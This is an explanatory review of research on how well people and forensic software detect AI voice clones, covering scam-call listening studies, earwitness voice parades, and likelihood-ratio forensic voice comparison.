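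How often players caught fakes depended heavily on the type of system. They caught 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, nearly the same as Barrington's figure for ElevenLabs clones. They caught 65.9% from systems that, like Mistral's Voxtral, generate speech token by token with a language model, and 75% to 77% from two other types of generator. An average over many systems, some several years old, therefore overstates how well people would detect a current commercial clone.

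### Scam scripts and the cues that mislead

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, used clips that sounded like the start of a scam call, with four scripts about a compromised bank account, a tax problem, a lottery win and a game-show prize. Two American men recorded each script in a calm and an urgent tone, and the speech service Play.ht generated the same scripts and tones with two stock voices. None of the voices were clones of real people, so the experiment tests only whether listeners can tell human speech from synthetic speech. Twenty-two Americans heard all 16 clips, each 10 to 15 seconds long, and answered "AI", "human" or "unsure".

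The listeners gave the right answer 132 times out of 352, or 37.5%, and Bhatti and colleagues conclude that they did reliably worse than guessing. But that score counts every "unsure" as wrong. Someone who answered "unsure" a quarter of the time and otherwise guessed at random would also score 37.5%. The paper's clip-by-clip results imply that between 11% and 21% of all answers were "unsure". Without those, the listeners were right 42% to 47% of the time, still below half but much closer to guessing. Their d′, a measure of how well they could tell the clips apart, was near zero.

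The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight synthetic clips and "AI" for five of the eight human ones. There were only two human speakers, so a stiff performance by one of them could account for much of the second result. People reading a scam script in an urgent tone for a researcher may sound like they are acting.

Many listeners were confident in their wrong answers. Nearly half were "very confident" about at least five of the clips. The nine listeners who had taken part in a cybersecurity awareness program did only slightly better than the group as a whole, getting 9.6 clips wrong on average compared with 10.

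The listeners' explanations show how they went wrong. They took hesitations, filler words, stumbles, audible breaths and emotion as signs of a person, and a smooth, very clear or flat delivery as a sign of a machine. But the researchers had written the same "uh" and "um" into the scripts for both kinds of voice, and some of the human readings were monotone. A few listeners reasoned from the situation instead, for instance that a bank would probably use an automated voice.

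Barrington's listeners relied on similar cues. In the authenticity test they most often mentioned inflection, breathing and background noise. They mentioned background noise 79 times across both tests, but the researchers found no significant effect of noise levels on performance. Instant cloning copies noise and mouth clicks from the reference recording, so a scammer who starts from a noisy voicemail may get these "human" cues without extra work.

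Some cues may still help. Every listener correctly classified six of Barrington's clips, all of them real recordings with audible noise, mouth clicks and hesitations. The most accurate fifth of listeners mentioned the pace of speech more often than the least accurate fifth, who mentioned breathing as much as inflection. The team analyzed these self-reports afterwards, so the results don't show that teaching people to listen for pace would improve accuracy.

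Practice with feedback improves accuracy slightly. Müller and Choong's players were right 67.0% of the time in their first five rounds and 71.0% after more than 15, and they stopped improving after about 20. Part of that gain may come from weaker players giving up, since only 136 of the 1,768 reached round 50.

### Accents and disordered voices

Most of these experiments used fluent English speakers without strong regional accents or voice problems. Cloning seems to work less well for people whose speech is less typical.

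Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech and Their Voice Clones*, cloned the voices of 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. They used ElevenLabs and two other systems, giving each about 20 seconds of speech per person. Sixty-seven native Mandarin speakers compared each clone with its original on a five-point scale, and rated the clones of accented speakers as less like the originals. The listeners also found the clones easier to understand than the original speakers, with a larger improvement for accented speakers. This is probably because the software shifts accents towards the standard, which makes the speech clearer but less like the speaker.

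Speaker-embedding models did not detect the same loss. Three of the five that Yang and colleagues tested placed accented clones further from their originals, but recordings of the same accented speaker also differed more from each other. Once the team subtracted this natural variation, the gap disappeared. A developer who checks clones only by similarity score could therefore miss a change that listeners notice.

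The experiment may understate how well an accented person's family would spot a clone. Yang and colleagues excluded listeners from the accented speakers' dialect region so that familiarity with the accent would not affect the results. But a scammer using such a clone would often be calling people from that region, who are probably quicker to hear that the accent is wrong.

A listener's own accent also affects which voices sound real. In the Queen Mary study, the listeners, who all lived in the UK, rated British-accented voices as more real than American-accented ones. The difference was roughly the same for synthetic and human voices, so a clone with the local accent has a small advantage.

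Illness can also make a voice hard to copy. In the Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (2026), Pasquale Bottalico and colleagues describe cloning six healthy speakers and six with dysphonia, a condition that makes the voice rough, strained or breathy, from about a minute of speech each. More than 60 listeners found the clones of healthy voices difficult to detect but had more success with the clones of dysphonic voices. The dysphonic clones were also easier to understand in background noise than the real speakers, so the software seems to have smoothed away part of the disorder. With six speakers in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain, but it fits the results for accents and ElevenLabs' own warning about distinctive voices.

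### Other languages and older listeners

In *Human perception of audio deepfakes*, San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues (2025) asked 28 native speakers of Spanish and 26 of Japanese to classify 80 clips as human or synthetic. The clips came from audiobooks and interviews in both languages, and the team had generated half of them with ElevenLabs. Listeners were right 59% of the time, equivalent to a d′ of about 0.5 for a listener with no bias towards either answer, and they did better on the authentic clips. They explained their choices by intonation, rhythm, pauses, breathing and laughter much more than by the pronunciation of individual sounds.

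This is close to Barrington's result with English, so the weakness is not limited to English speakers. The evidence is mixed on whether people do better in their native language. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites earlier work in which native speakers had an advantage. Native English speakers also did better in the 2021 version of Müller and Choong's game, but their advantage in the 2026 version was not significant. This may be because the newer systems make fewer of the pronunciation errors that only a native speaker would notice.

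Evidence on older listeners is thin. Müller and Choong found no meaningful trend with age, but their analysis covers players aged 18 to 49. Barrington's listeners ranged up to 77 and age had no significant effect, but their average age was 35. Lavan and colleagues cite research in which older adults were less sensitive to synthetic speech than younger ones and thought it sounded more natural. The two larger studies offer little reassurance to families worried about scam calls to a grandparent.

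### Longer clips and open questions

People have more to go on in a longer clip. In Barrington's authenticity test, accuracy rose with the length of the clip, and the researchers also report that listeners did better on spontaneous speech than on sentences read aloud. (The coefficient that they print for scripted speech has the opposite sign, probably because of a labeling slip.)

Spontaneous answers also tended to be longer, so the team ran a follow-up with 30 new listeners and 25 new clips, including some long scripted ones and short spontaneous ones. Median accuracy was 57% for speech read aloud, 77% for spontaneous speech and 83% for clips that combined the two. Length correlated weakly with accuracy (about 0.25). In a statistical model that included both length and spontaneity, neither had a significant effect of its own, so it is still unclear which of them helps.

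Barrington and colleagues suggest that people who doubt a caller should keep them talking and ask open-ended questions. This advice is sensible and easy to follow, but nobody in the experiment held a conversation. The clones repeated the real speakers' spontaneous answers. A scammer has to invent answers on the spot, and their content or a delay could give the clone away. But a live conversation also gives the scammer more time to frighten the listener.

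In the identity test, listeners answered "same" more often for longer clips, but the analysis combined pairs of real recordings with pairs that included a clone. If the effect holds for clones alone, a longer call could make a caller sound more like the daughter they claim to be, while also making the voice sound less human.

### Listeners who know the speaker

Nearly all of these judgments concern strangers, while a family-emergency scam depends on a voice the victim knows well. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* summarizes one of the few exceptions, an earlier experiment in which researchers cloned the voice of a university professor the participants knew. They correctly recognized the clone only 37% of the time. According to the same paper, a large share of studies find accuracy between 60% and 80%, so familiarity with the professor's voice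 apparently did not protect these listeners.

This seems to conflict with the evidence that people identify personally familiar voices very accurately, but the two findings may concern different abilities. Someone who recognizes a voice at once may stop listening for signs of a machine, so familiarity could make a clone more convincing if it is good enough to be recognized. Familiarity should make a slightly inaccurate clone easier to detect, because a close relative knows how the real person sounds when tired, amused or upset. The professor's clone is only one voice, and students know a lecturer much less well than a mother knows her son.

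## Earwitness experiments: memory for a stranger's voice

In the identity tests, listeners heard two recordings one after the other. An earwitness, who heard an offender but did not see them, has only a memory to compare with a recording. The offender may have worn a mask, attacked from behind or used a telephone. Police in England and Wales can test an earwitness with a voice parade, a line-up of recorded voices from which the witness may pick one or none.

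Research on how voice memory fades began after the 1935 US trial of Bruno Hauptmann, who was convicted of kidnapping and murdering the infant son of the aviator Charles Lindbergh. Lindbergh said that Hauptmann's voice matched one he had heard call out a few words at the ransom payment three years earlier. Wilding, Cook and Davis (2000), in *Sound familiar?*, write that the court had almost no experiments to go on, and that the case prompted McGehee (1937) to run some. Her student listeners heard a stranger speak and, after a delay, tried to pick out that person's voice from five, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. They were right 83% of the time after a day, 81% after a week, 69% after two weeks, 57% after a month and 13% after five months.

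McGehee's listeners knew that the right voice was one of the five. A witness in a criminal case does not know whether the culprit's voice is included, because the police may have arrested the wrong person. Her figures therefore measure how quickly people forget a voice, but not how often they would pick an innocent person's voice.

### How police build a voice parade

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, published guidance on voice parades in 2003. John McFarlane, a detective sergeant, and Francis Nolan, a specialist in speech sounds, had worked out the method for a murder trial the year before, largely by adapting the rules for identifying faces. McDougall's *Ear-catching versus eye-catching?* describes the steps.

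1. A forensic phonetician listens to the suspect's recorded police interview. If the voice is very unusual, the phonetician advises against a parade.
2. The phonetician cuts short, harmless phrases out of the interview, such as "about half past three", and joins them in a jumbled order to make a sample one minute long.
3. The police supply at least 20 interviews from unconnected cases, with speakers of similar age and ethnic, regional and social background. From these the phonetician chooses eight similar-sounding speakers, called foils, and makes a sample of each.
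4. People who know only the outline of the case listen to the nine samples and rate how likely each speaker is to be talking about the crime. If the suspect's sample gets an extreme rating, the parade is unfair.
5. The witness hears all nine voices at least once, can ask to hear any of them again, and then picks one or none.

When the Home Office issued this guidance, nobody had tested on listeners whether one minute was the right sample length or nine the right number of voices. The British research project Improving Voice Identification Procedures, which collected data between 2019 and 2024, set out to test both.

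### What 271 earwitnesses chose

*Identifying unfamiliar voices* (Pautz, McDougall and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 271 people aged 18 to 40 took part in a simulated voice parade online. Each person heard one minute of a young man talking on the phone to an accomplice, whose side of the call had been removed. The researchers had told participants only that the study was about voice perception, because real witnesses rarely know they will have to remember a voice. Participants then spent five minutes searching for names of fruit in a word puzzle while a recording of a noisy lobby played.

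They then heard nine voices, once each, in samples of 15, 30 or 60 seconds. The team told them that the speaker might or might not be among the nine. He was there for about half the participants, and a similar-sounding man took his place for the others. Each person did only one parade. The team used six different speakers from four accent groups, so the results do not depend on one memorable voice.

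| Answer | Speaker present (134 people) | Speaker absent (137 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The right voice | 38% | – |
| A wrong voice | 55% | 85% |
| "None" | 7% | 15% |

Someone choosing at random among the ten possible answers would be right 10% of the time. The participants did much better than that when the speaker was present, but no better than chance when the speaker was absent. They had some idea which of the nine voices was most like the one they remembered, but almost no idea whether it was close enough to be the same person. *Voice parade procedures* reports a similar result from an earlier experiment with 92 people, in which 39% found the speaker when he was present and 6% correctly answered "none" when he was absent.

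One explanation is that witnesses compare the nine voices with each other and choose the best match, which always exists. Smith, Roeser and colleagues suggest another in *Evaluating Earwitness Identification Procedures*: listeners attribute differences between the remembered voice and one in the parade to normal variation in one person's speech, and so accept a stranger. Both explanations could be true.

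The test was hard because Pautz and colleagues chose foils who sounded like the speaker, as a phonetician would, and because their participants had nothing at stake. But the studio-quality recordings and a wait of only five minutes made it easier.

### How much a pick is worth

A court wants to know how likely it is that the suspect is the offender, given that the witness picked him. The experiment had no designated innocent suspect, so answering requires assuming that wrong picks spread evenly over the nine voices. Witnesses would then pick an innocent suspect about 9% of the time, which is one ninth of the 85%.

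Suppose the police hold 1,000 parades, and in half of them the suspect really is the offender. In those 500 parades witnesses pick him 190 times, which is 38%. In the other 500 they pick the innocent suspect about 47 times. Of 237 picks of a suspect, 190 are right:

0.38 / (0.38 + 0.094) ≈ 0.80

With even starting odds, a pick is therefore right about 80% of the time. A pick in the parade is about four times as probable if the suspect is the offender (0.38) as if he is not (0.094), which gives a likelihood ratio of about 4. If the police have little other evidence against a man and the chance that he did it is only one in ten, a pick raises that chance to about 31%.

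Assuming that wrong picks are spread evenly is also the most favorable assumption for the procedure. If police arrested a man partly because he sounds like the witness's description, he will draw more than an even share of the wrong picks. If 20% of witnesses picked an innocent suspect, the likelihood ratio would fall to 1.9, and with even prior odds of guilt, a pick of the suspect would be right about 66% of the time.

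A smaller parade has the same drawback. Pautz and colleagues repeated the experiment with six voices and 270 new people, and found no meaningful difference in performance. But an innocent suspect among six has about a 14% chance of being picked. If the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the rate of correct picks is still 38%, a witness who picks the suspect would be right about 73% of the time. The researchers recommend keeping nine voices for this reason, though eight foils are harder to find than five.

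### Delay, sample length and warnings

*Time to reflect on voice parades* (Pautz, McDougall and colleagues, 2023) compared a five-minute wait with one of about 24 hours, using 180 people for each, and found no meaningful difference. Asking people to spend a moment thinking about the voice did not help. This fits McGehee's results, in which recognition had hardly dropped after a week. But a real parade typically takes place about three weeks after the crime, and by then McGehee's listeners recognised the voice considerably less often.

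Nolan, Pautz and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of reflection and retention intervals on earwitness accuracy*, cite an in-person experiment from 2015 in which 76% of participants correctly identified the speaker after a week, compared with 30% to 40% in their own online experiment. They suspect that people pay less attention online. But the 2015 participants also knew in advance that they would have to recognize the voice, which few witnesses do, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to how witnesses to a crime would perform.

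Shorter samples don't seem to make listeners less accurate. In the nine-voice experiment, 45% of listeners identified the speaker with 15-second samples, 32% with 30-second samples and 37% with 60-second samples. The researchers suggest that short samples are easier to keep apart in memory, long ones carry more information, and medium ones have neither advantage. The dip at 30 seconds recurred in the six-voice experiment, but the explanation is a guess made after the fact, and direct comparisons between the lengths gave negligible evidence of any difference. The team calculated that the design had only a 31% chance of supporting a small effect, so shorter samples could still reduce accuracy slightly. The researchers judged the saving in preparation time worth that risk.

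The evidence on warnings is less clear. Smith and colleagues tested 533 people from a pool with well above average scores on a face-memory test. Some read only that the perpetrator might or might not be present. Others also read that picking someone when he was absent could lead to a wrongful conviction. When witnesses heard all the voices before deciding, as the guidance recommends, the stronger warning cut false picks from 86% to 73%, while correct picks fell only from 47% to 45%. False picks fell similarly when people answered after each voice.

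Smith and colleagues concluded that a strong warning makes people more reluctant to choose without making them better at choosing, but they still saw it as a simple way to protect innocent suspects. In 2025, McDougall, Saunders and Smith recommended against it in *The 'IVIP' Project*. They report a further experiment with three strengths of warning, in which the two stronger ones also reduced correct picks and left witnesses no better than chance at telling the perpetrator from the foils. They give no counts for that experiment, yet their recommendation depends heavily on it, because the strong warning would look worthwhile if the 2-point drop in Smith and colleagues' figures were the only evidence.

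### Confident witnesses and guilty-sounding voices

Jurors can hear how sure a witness sounds but cannot directly check the witness's memory. In one of Smith and colleagues' comparisons, people rated their confidence at about 8 out of 10 on average, but only 46% were right when the speaker was present and 11% when he was absent.

Confidence is weakly related to accuracy. In all eight conditions across the nine-voice experiment by Pautz and colleagues and the two experiments by Smith and colleagues, people who were right tended to be more confident than people who were wrong. The evidence for a link was convincing in only three of those conditions, and *Voice parade procedures* found no relationship. A weak link that small experiments often miss would produce this pattern. Such a link is of little use in court, because someone who is 8 out of 10 sure is still more likely than not to be mistaken.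 *Voice parade procedures* also cites studies in which mock jurors tended to find voice identification convincing and confident witnesses persuasive.

Stereotypes may influence which voice a witness picks. In *Stereotyped accent judgements in forensic contexts* (2025), 180 people from across the UK heard ten men, each with a different British accent, after the researchers had matched the men's pitch and adjusted unusual speaking speeds. Half the listeners rated the men's social traits, and half rated how likely each man was to behave in various ways, including committing crimes. Listeners generally rated men whose accents suggested low status as more likely to offend, although this varied with the type of crime. In the project's data record, *Improving Voice Identification Procedures Experimental Data, 2019-2024*, the speaker of standard southern English was rated least likely to commit crimes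 and the Liverpool speaker most likely. Because only one man represented each accent, the ratings may partly reflect reactions to the individual speakers.

Accent should matter less in a well-made parade because the foils share the suspect's accent, but other vocal qualities still vary. In the data record, listeners associated slower speech with criminal behavior, and the voices picked most often from parades also got worse ratings for character and criminality. This is a correlation, and some third factor could explain both the picks and the ratings. If the stereotype does influence the choice, an innocent suspect who happens to sound guilty has a higher than 9% risk of being picked. The mock-witness test in the Home Office procedure is meant to identify such suspects before the real witness hears them.

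### The proposal to put parades in the police code

Few police officers run voice parades. McDougall and colleagues report that only four of the 43 forces in England and Wales could confirm using one between 2005 and 2015, and that seven refused to as a matter of policy. A voice parade costs several thousand pounds, while a video parade of faces costs a few hundred. In their survey of 58 officers, 5% knew that the 2003 guidance existed. Most of the answers came through the Metropolitan Police's audio laboratory, where people ought to be better informed, so the figure for all officers may be lower.

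Voice parades also have a weak legal status. Code D, the police code of practice on identifying suspects, mentions them only to say that it does not prevent them. The Court of Appeal held in 1999 that the code applies only to visual identification, and in 2021 it again declined to find a duty to hold a voice parade. But in Ireland, an appeal court overturned a conviction in 2015 because the police had not held a proper one.

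McDougall and colleagues propose adding voice parades to Code D, with nine voices, 15-second samples and the ordinary warning. The defense could then point to a fixed standard if the police departed from it. A breach would not automatically exclude the evidence, because judges already weigh how serious a breach is and whether the police acted in bad faith.

The proposal would make parades cheaper and more uniform, but it would not change the rate of false picks. It might help some suspects. The Court of Appeal remarked in *Hersey* (1997) that a parade can be as useful to the accused as to the prosecution. In the figures from Pautz and colleagues, witnesses answered "none" about half as often when the speaker was present as when he was absent, so that answer should roughly halve the odds that the suspect is the speaker. This estimate is rough because only 29 people answered "none".

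### When the voice on the phone is a clone

None of these experiments used cloned voices, and most of their numbers do not transfer to the typical scam call. In a voice parade, a witness tries to pick out a stranger she has heard before. When a caller claims to be her son, she compares the caller with a voice she has known for years and has only one name to accept or reject. People recognize familiar voices much better than strangers' voices. The 38% therefore does not estimate how often she would recognize her son, and the 85% does not estimate how often she would accept an impostor.

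Smith and colleagues suggested that listeners in voice parades put mismatches down to normal variation in the stranger's voice. Listeners may well do the same with an imperfect clone of a relative, particularly when the caller says he is hurt or has a cold, but nobody has tested this on clones of familiar people.

Voice parades become relevant again when the victim did not know the voice, for instance because the caller posed as a bank employee, and the police later ask her to identify him. The following is reasoning, not a finding. Suppose the scammer cloned an innocent man's voice, and the police trace the voice to that man and put him in a parade. A victim with a good memory will correctly recognize the voice and pick him.

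The likelihood ratio of 4 compares a suspect whose voice the witness heard with one whose voice she did not, so it does not apply here. The court now has to decide whether the man made the call or somebody cloned his voice, and the witness is nearly as likely to pick him in either case. Tang and Groh's listeners, who did not have to remember anything, accepted 69% of real recordings and 59% of clones. If a voice parade produced the same rates, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.2, which is almost no evidence. Better warnings or a shorter delay would not raise it much, since a witness who remembered the voice better would pick its owner more often in both cases. The police would need evidence other than the voice, such as phone or payment records.

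A scammer can also use a designed voice, which is not copied from a real person. The correct answer in any voice parade is then "none", but only 15% of witnesses gave that answer when the speaker was absent.

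## Forensic voice comparison, tested against listeners and against clones

If police have a recording of the offender, they need not rely on a witness's memory of the voice. In forensic voice comparison, an expert compares that recording with one of the suspect, such as a police interview, and tells the court how strongly the two recordings indicate the same speaker. The methods have changed greatly since the 1960s, but their designers all assumed that a person was speaking in both recordings.

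### The voiceprint and its rejection

In 1962 Lawrence Kersta of Bell Telephone Laboratories proposed identifying speakers from spectrograms, charts that show how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. Examiners compared spectrograms of ten common words by eye. Kersta called this voiceprint identification, by analogy with fingerprints, and reported that the examiners named the right speaker 99.65% of the time.

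His test was much easier than a criminal case. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, note that the right speaker was always among the candidates and that the recordings dated from about the same time. According to OSAC's *Standard Guide to the Forensic Speaker Recognition Landscape* (2024), the examiners were high-school students with a week of training, who could not hear the recordings or answer "not sure". (OSAC is a body that drafts forensic standards in the United States.)

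Two other Bell researchers, Gray and Kopp, had been more cautious in a wartime report that stayed secret until 1960. They wanted examiners to measure many features of a voice, check the result by ear and collect data on how common each feature was, because a feature that many people share is weak evidence of identity. Kersta's method left out nearly all of these steps.

Later tests found more errors. At Michigan State University, 29 trained examiners made nearly 35,000 comparisons. Under conditions meant to resemble casework, they wrongly matched different speakers about 6% of the time and wrongly separated recordings of one speaker about 13% of the time. FBI examiners reported error rates below 1%, but they reached a decision in only about a third of 2,000 comparisons. In *People v. King* (1968), a US appeal court rejected voiceprints as identification evidence after seven defense witnesses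 opposed Kersta's claims. Some other courts kept admitting them.

Forensic specialists object mainly to the analogy between voices and fingerprints. Unlike a fingerprint, which hardly changes over a lifetime, a voice changes with mood, illness, tiredness and age. Queen Elizabeth II's vowels, for example, shifted substantially between her Christmas broadcasts of the 1950s and those of around 1970. Different people's voices also overlap, so two recordings of one person can look less alike than recordings of two different people.

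Examiners in many places nevertheless still use voiceprints. An INTERPOL survey with 91 responses from 69 countries found that spectrogram-based methods were the most common among respondents in Africa, Asia, the Middle East, and South and Central America. Japan's police research institute still describes "individual identification by voiceprint" on its website, and the forensic laboratories of the Indian state of Maharashtra call the voice "akin to a fingerprint". Chinese standards tell examiners to combine listening with spectrograms and choose one of five conclusions, from "same speaker" to "not the same speaker", although Chinese researchers have also developed statistical methods.

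European and Australasian guidelines ask experts to report the strength of the evidence as a likelihood ratio. The United States has no uniform method, and OSAC describes seven approaches without recommending one. Experts in different countries could therefore compare the same two recordings and report the result differently, either as a verdict of "same speaker" or as a likelihood ratio.

### What the number means and how to test it

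As with a pick from a voice parade, the likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is under two competing explanations, which specialists call propositions:

LR = P(evidence, if the suspect spoke) / P(evidence, if someone else spoke)

The top of the fraction depends on similarity, which is how well the offender's recording fits the suspect's voice. The bottom depends on typicality, which is how often other people's voices would fit the recording equally well. Suppose the offender pronounces "s" in an unusual way, and so does the suspect in 90% of his recordings. If 45% of men with his accent do the same, the ratio is 0.9/0.45, or 2. If only 1% do, it is 90. The similarity is the same in both cases, so an expert who reports only that the voices match leaves out how common the shared feature is.

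"Someone else" must come from a relevant population, such as men with the offender's accent, because a feature that is rare in the whole country may be common in the offender's home town. The ratio is not the probability that the suspect is the speaker. If the suspect and 100 other men were equally likely to have made a call, a ratio of 100 raises the probability that he made it only to 50%.

Modern software compares speaker embeddings to produce a similarity score, but a score of 0.7 doesn't measure how much more probable the evidence is if both recordings are of the same speaker than if they are of different speakers. To convert scores into that ratio, engineers calibrate the software by running it on many pairs of recordings whose speakers they know and fitting a curve to the results. If the calibration is good, a ratio of 100 turns up about 100 times as often for same-speaker pairs as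 for different-speaker pairs.

They then validate the system on other pairs of recordings, which should resemble those in the case. If the offender spoke on a noisy phone line and the suspect in an echoing interview room, each test pair should include one recording of each kind. Benchmark results are a poor substitute for this testing. One widely used embedding model has an equal error rate of 0.87% on a standard test set, but *The Voiceprint Fallacy* warns against treating such a figure as the error rate in a particular case.

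The standard measure of error for likelihood ratios is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-speaker pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-speaker pairs]

A lower Cllr is better. A system that always gives a ratio of 1 provides the court with no information and has a Cllr of 1. The measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. For a same-speaker pair, a ratio of 100 adds only 0.014 to the first sum, while a ratio of 1/100 adds 6.7. A system that makes enough confident mistakes scores above 1, and a court would be better off without it.

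### Judges and juries against the software

Many judges have assumed that courts do not need an expert to compare voices. Australia's High Court has called recognizing a speaker by voice "a commonplace of human experience", and a US federal court excluded an expert because the jury was "perfectly well-equipped" to do the comparison. This assumption can keep experts out of court, because common-law courts admit expert testimony only if it could help the judge or jury reach a better decision.

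*Speaker identification in courtroom contexts* (Basu, Bali and colleagues, 2022) compared listeners with software on 61 pairs of recordings modeled on a real case, 31 with the same speaker and 30 with different speakers. In each pair, one recording imitated a compressed landline call with people talking in the background, and the other imitated an interview in an echoing room with a noisy ventilation system. All the speakers were Australian men, and each clip lasted about 15 seconds.

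The team recruited 169 listeners with university degrees as stand-ins for judges. For each pair of voices, listeners chose whether the voices' properties were more likely if the speakers were the same or different, and entered how many times more likely. The software, E3FS3, computed speaker embeddings and converted its scores to calibrated likelihood ratios. Some of the researchers helped develop E3FS3, and one directs a forensic consulting company, so they had a stake in the result.

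E3FS3 had a Cllr of 0.42, whereas it had scored 0.21 on longer recordings. The best of the 169 listeners scored 0.51, and 104 scored 1 or worse. Familiarity with the language helped, since 75% of the Spanish speakers scored 1 or worse, compared with 57% of the Australians and 54% of the North Americans.

One reviewer objected that the listeners may not have understood how to assign a likelihood ratio. Two of them show how much this can matter. One almost always entered 100 and had a Cllr of 2.29, and another always entered 2 and had a Cllr of 0.93. Calculating back from these scores shows that both misjudged about a third of the pairs, so they were about equally good at telling speakers apart. A likelihood ratio of 2 was close to right for that level of skill, and the first listener scored far worse only because of overconfidence.

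The researchers replied that nobody calibrates judges either. The software was also more accurate than the listeners when the researchers ignored the size of the numbers and counted only whether each answer favored the correct conclusion. It was right on 87% of the pairs, more than any listener.

Seeing the software's output helped listeners, but none of them improved on its score. Another 57 North Americans read an explanation of E3FS3 and its validation, then saw its ratio for each pair while they listened. They did much better than the North Americans who had only listened. The best of them scored 0.43, slightly worse than the software's 0.42, and the best performers were those who stayed close to its ratios. By accuracy, one participant matched the software and another beat it, with 89%. The researchers conclude that judges should rely exclusively on a validated system and not adjust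 its result by ear.

Listeners also leaned towards "different speakers". Compared with the software, over 90% of them did so, and their ratios were typically a little over half as large as the software's. Basu, Weber and colleagues (2023), in Part II of *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, suspected that the poor recordings were the cause, but the tendency persisted when they warned listeners about the sound quality and when they played high-quality versions. Jurors may lean the other way, because they know that the police believe the defendant is the speaker. The experiments gave listeners no such information.

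Juries discuss evidence, so Bali, Basu and colleagues (2024) tested groups in Part III of *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*. Jury-eligible Australians met in video calls, and each group had to choose a foreperson, listen to 12 of the original pairs and agree on a ratio without averaging or taking a majority vote. The team planned for groups of 12 but had trouble recruiting, so only one of the 23 groups analyzed had 12 members. The others had at least five.

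The groups' median Cllr was 0.68, far better than most individuals scored. The groups also beat the average of their members' independent answers, which surprised the researchers. The software scored 0.60 on these pairs and beat 18 of the 23 groups.

| Who judged | Pairs | Best Cllr | Software's Cllr | Number who beat the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 169 individuals | 61 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0 |
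| 57 individuals shown the software's ratios | 61 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 23 groups | 12 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 5 |

The software and the groups were nearly even by plain error rate. The software beat 13 groups if an answer of 1 counts as an error. If such answers are left out, it beat 10 groups and eight did better. Bali and colleagues prefer Cllr because a court will give more weight to a ratio of 1,000 than to a ratio of 2. That is reasonable, but with 12 pairs, one wrong answer changes the error rate by eight percentage points, so neither comparison is precise.

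The choice of pairs also put the software at a disadvantage. To cover the full range of its ratios, the team included more pairs that were difficult for the software than a random draw would have. Random sets of 12 pairs most often gave it a Cllr of about 0.41, and only one group scored better. But the groups might also have scored better on easier pairs.

Other research mostly agrees. Basu and colleagues describe an experiment by Hughes and colleagues with British voices, in which software had a Cllr of 0.26 and the best way of pooling listeners' answers gave 0.69. Listeners did better in a study of high-quality sentences under two seconds long, where their pooled and calibrated answers had a Cllr of 0.43, compared with 0.74 for an older type of software. None of this shows that software beats trained phoneticians. Two older studies found that practitioners who combined careful listening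 with acoustic measurements did at least as well as automatic systems.

### A third explanation

All the speakers in these experiments were human, including those used to calibrate and validate the software. When E3FS3 gives a ratio of 800, it compares the suspect with other Australian men and does not account for the possibility that somebody cloned the suspect's voice.

A Maryland school put its principal on leave after a recording, later found to be AI-generated, appeared to capture him making racist remarks. An expert who compared it with the principal's real speech might have found strong support for the conclusion that he was the speaker. Wormald, Gibb-Reid and Hughes write in *Forensic phonetic methods in authentic and synthetic sample comparison* that forensic specialists increasingly face the new question of whether a recording comes from a known person or a deepfake of that person,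 and that laboratories lack robust ways to answer it.

Suppose the evidence is a very close match between two recordings. The probability of such a match is 0.8 if the suspect spoke and 0.001 if another human did, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.001, or 800.

Now suppose that, if the suspect did not speak, there is a 10% chance that the recording is a clone of his voice, and that clones produce such a close match half the time. The probability of the evidence if he did not speak becomes

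0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0509

and the ratio falls to 0.8/0.0509, or about 16. If the odds that he spoke were 1 to 100 before anyone compared the voices, a ratio of 800 would make it 89% likely that he did. A ratio of 16 makes it about 14% likely.

Better speaker recognition barely helps. The right-hand column of the table assumes software so accurate that another person's voice would match this closely only one time in 10,000.

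| Chance of a clone, if the suspect did not speak | Ratio, current software | Ratio, software ten times as selective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 8,000 |
| 0.1% | 534 | 1,334 |
| 1% | 134 | 157 |
| 10% | 16 | 16 |
| 50% | 3 | 3 |

A test that distinguished the suspect's real speech from a clone would help much more. Suppose its result is ten times as probable for real speech as for a clone, whichever person is speaking. With a 10% chance of a clone, the ratio would rise from 16 to about 136.

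The chance that the voice was cloned has to come from the circumstances of the case, such as whether recordings of the suspect were publicly available and whether anyone had a reason to frame or impersonate him. An acoustics expert has no special knowledge of these. The expert could report a range of ratios, as in the table, and leave the court to decide which row applies.

Clones also complicate the advice that judges should follow the software and ignore their own ears. Basu's listeners never heard a clone, so the experiment does not show whether a person could usefully overrule the software when a voice is cloned. Tang and Groh's results suggest that people would not help much, since their listeners accepted clones nearly as often as real recordings.

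### How forensic software handles clones

The assumption in the calculation above that clones match closely half the time is only an illustration. Experiments on real clones have been small and have produced very different figures.

Roegner, Werner and Braun, in *Can Spoofed Voices Compromise an ASR system?*, tested Phonexia Voice Inspector, a commercial program for forensic automatic speaker recognition (ASR), on one German man. They recorded him on three consecutive days and made 30 clones of his voice with ElevenLabs and 30 with Zonos, an open-source model. The program compared each clone with four genuine recordings, first individually and then combined into a single sample of his voice. The table shows how often it correctly classified the clone as a different speaker.

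| Cloning model | Four genuine recordings, one at a time | Four genuine recordings combined |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 100% of 120 comparisons | 50% of 30 |
| Zonos | 90% of 120 | 0% of 30 |

Across all 300 comparisons the program was right 81% of the time, but 240 of them used one genuine recording at a time. When it had the combined sample, it accepted 45 of the 60 clones as the suspect. An examiner with several recordings of a suspect might well combine them, because more speech normally gives a better picture of a voice. The result may be because combining recordings averages out daily variation, and a clone resembles the speaker's average voice more than it resembles any one recording. The researchers do not offer an explanation, and results from one man's voice cannot settle the question.

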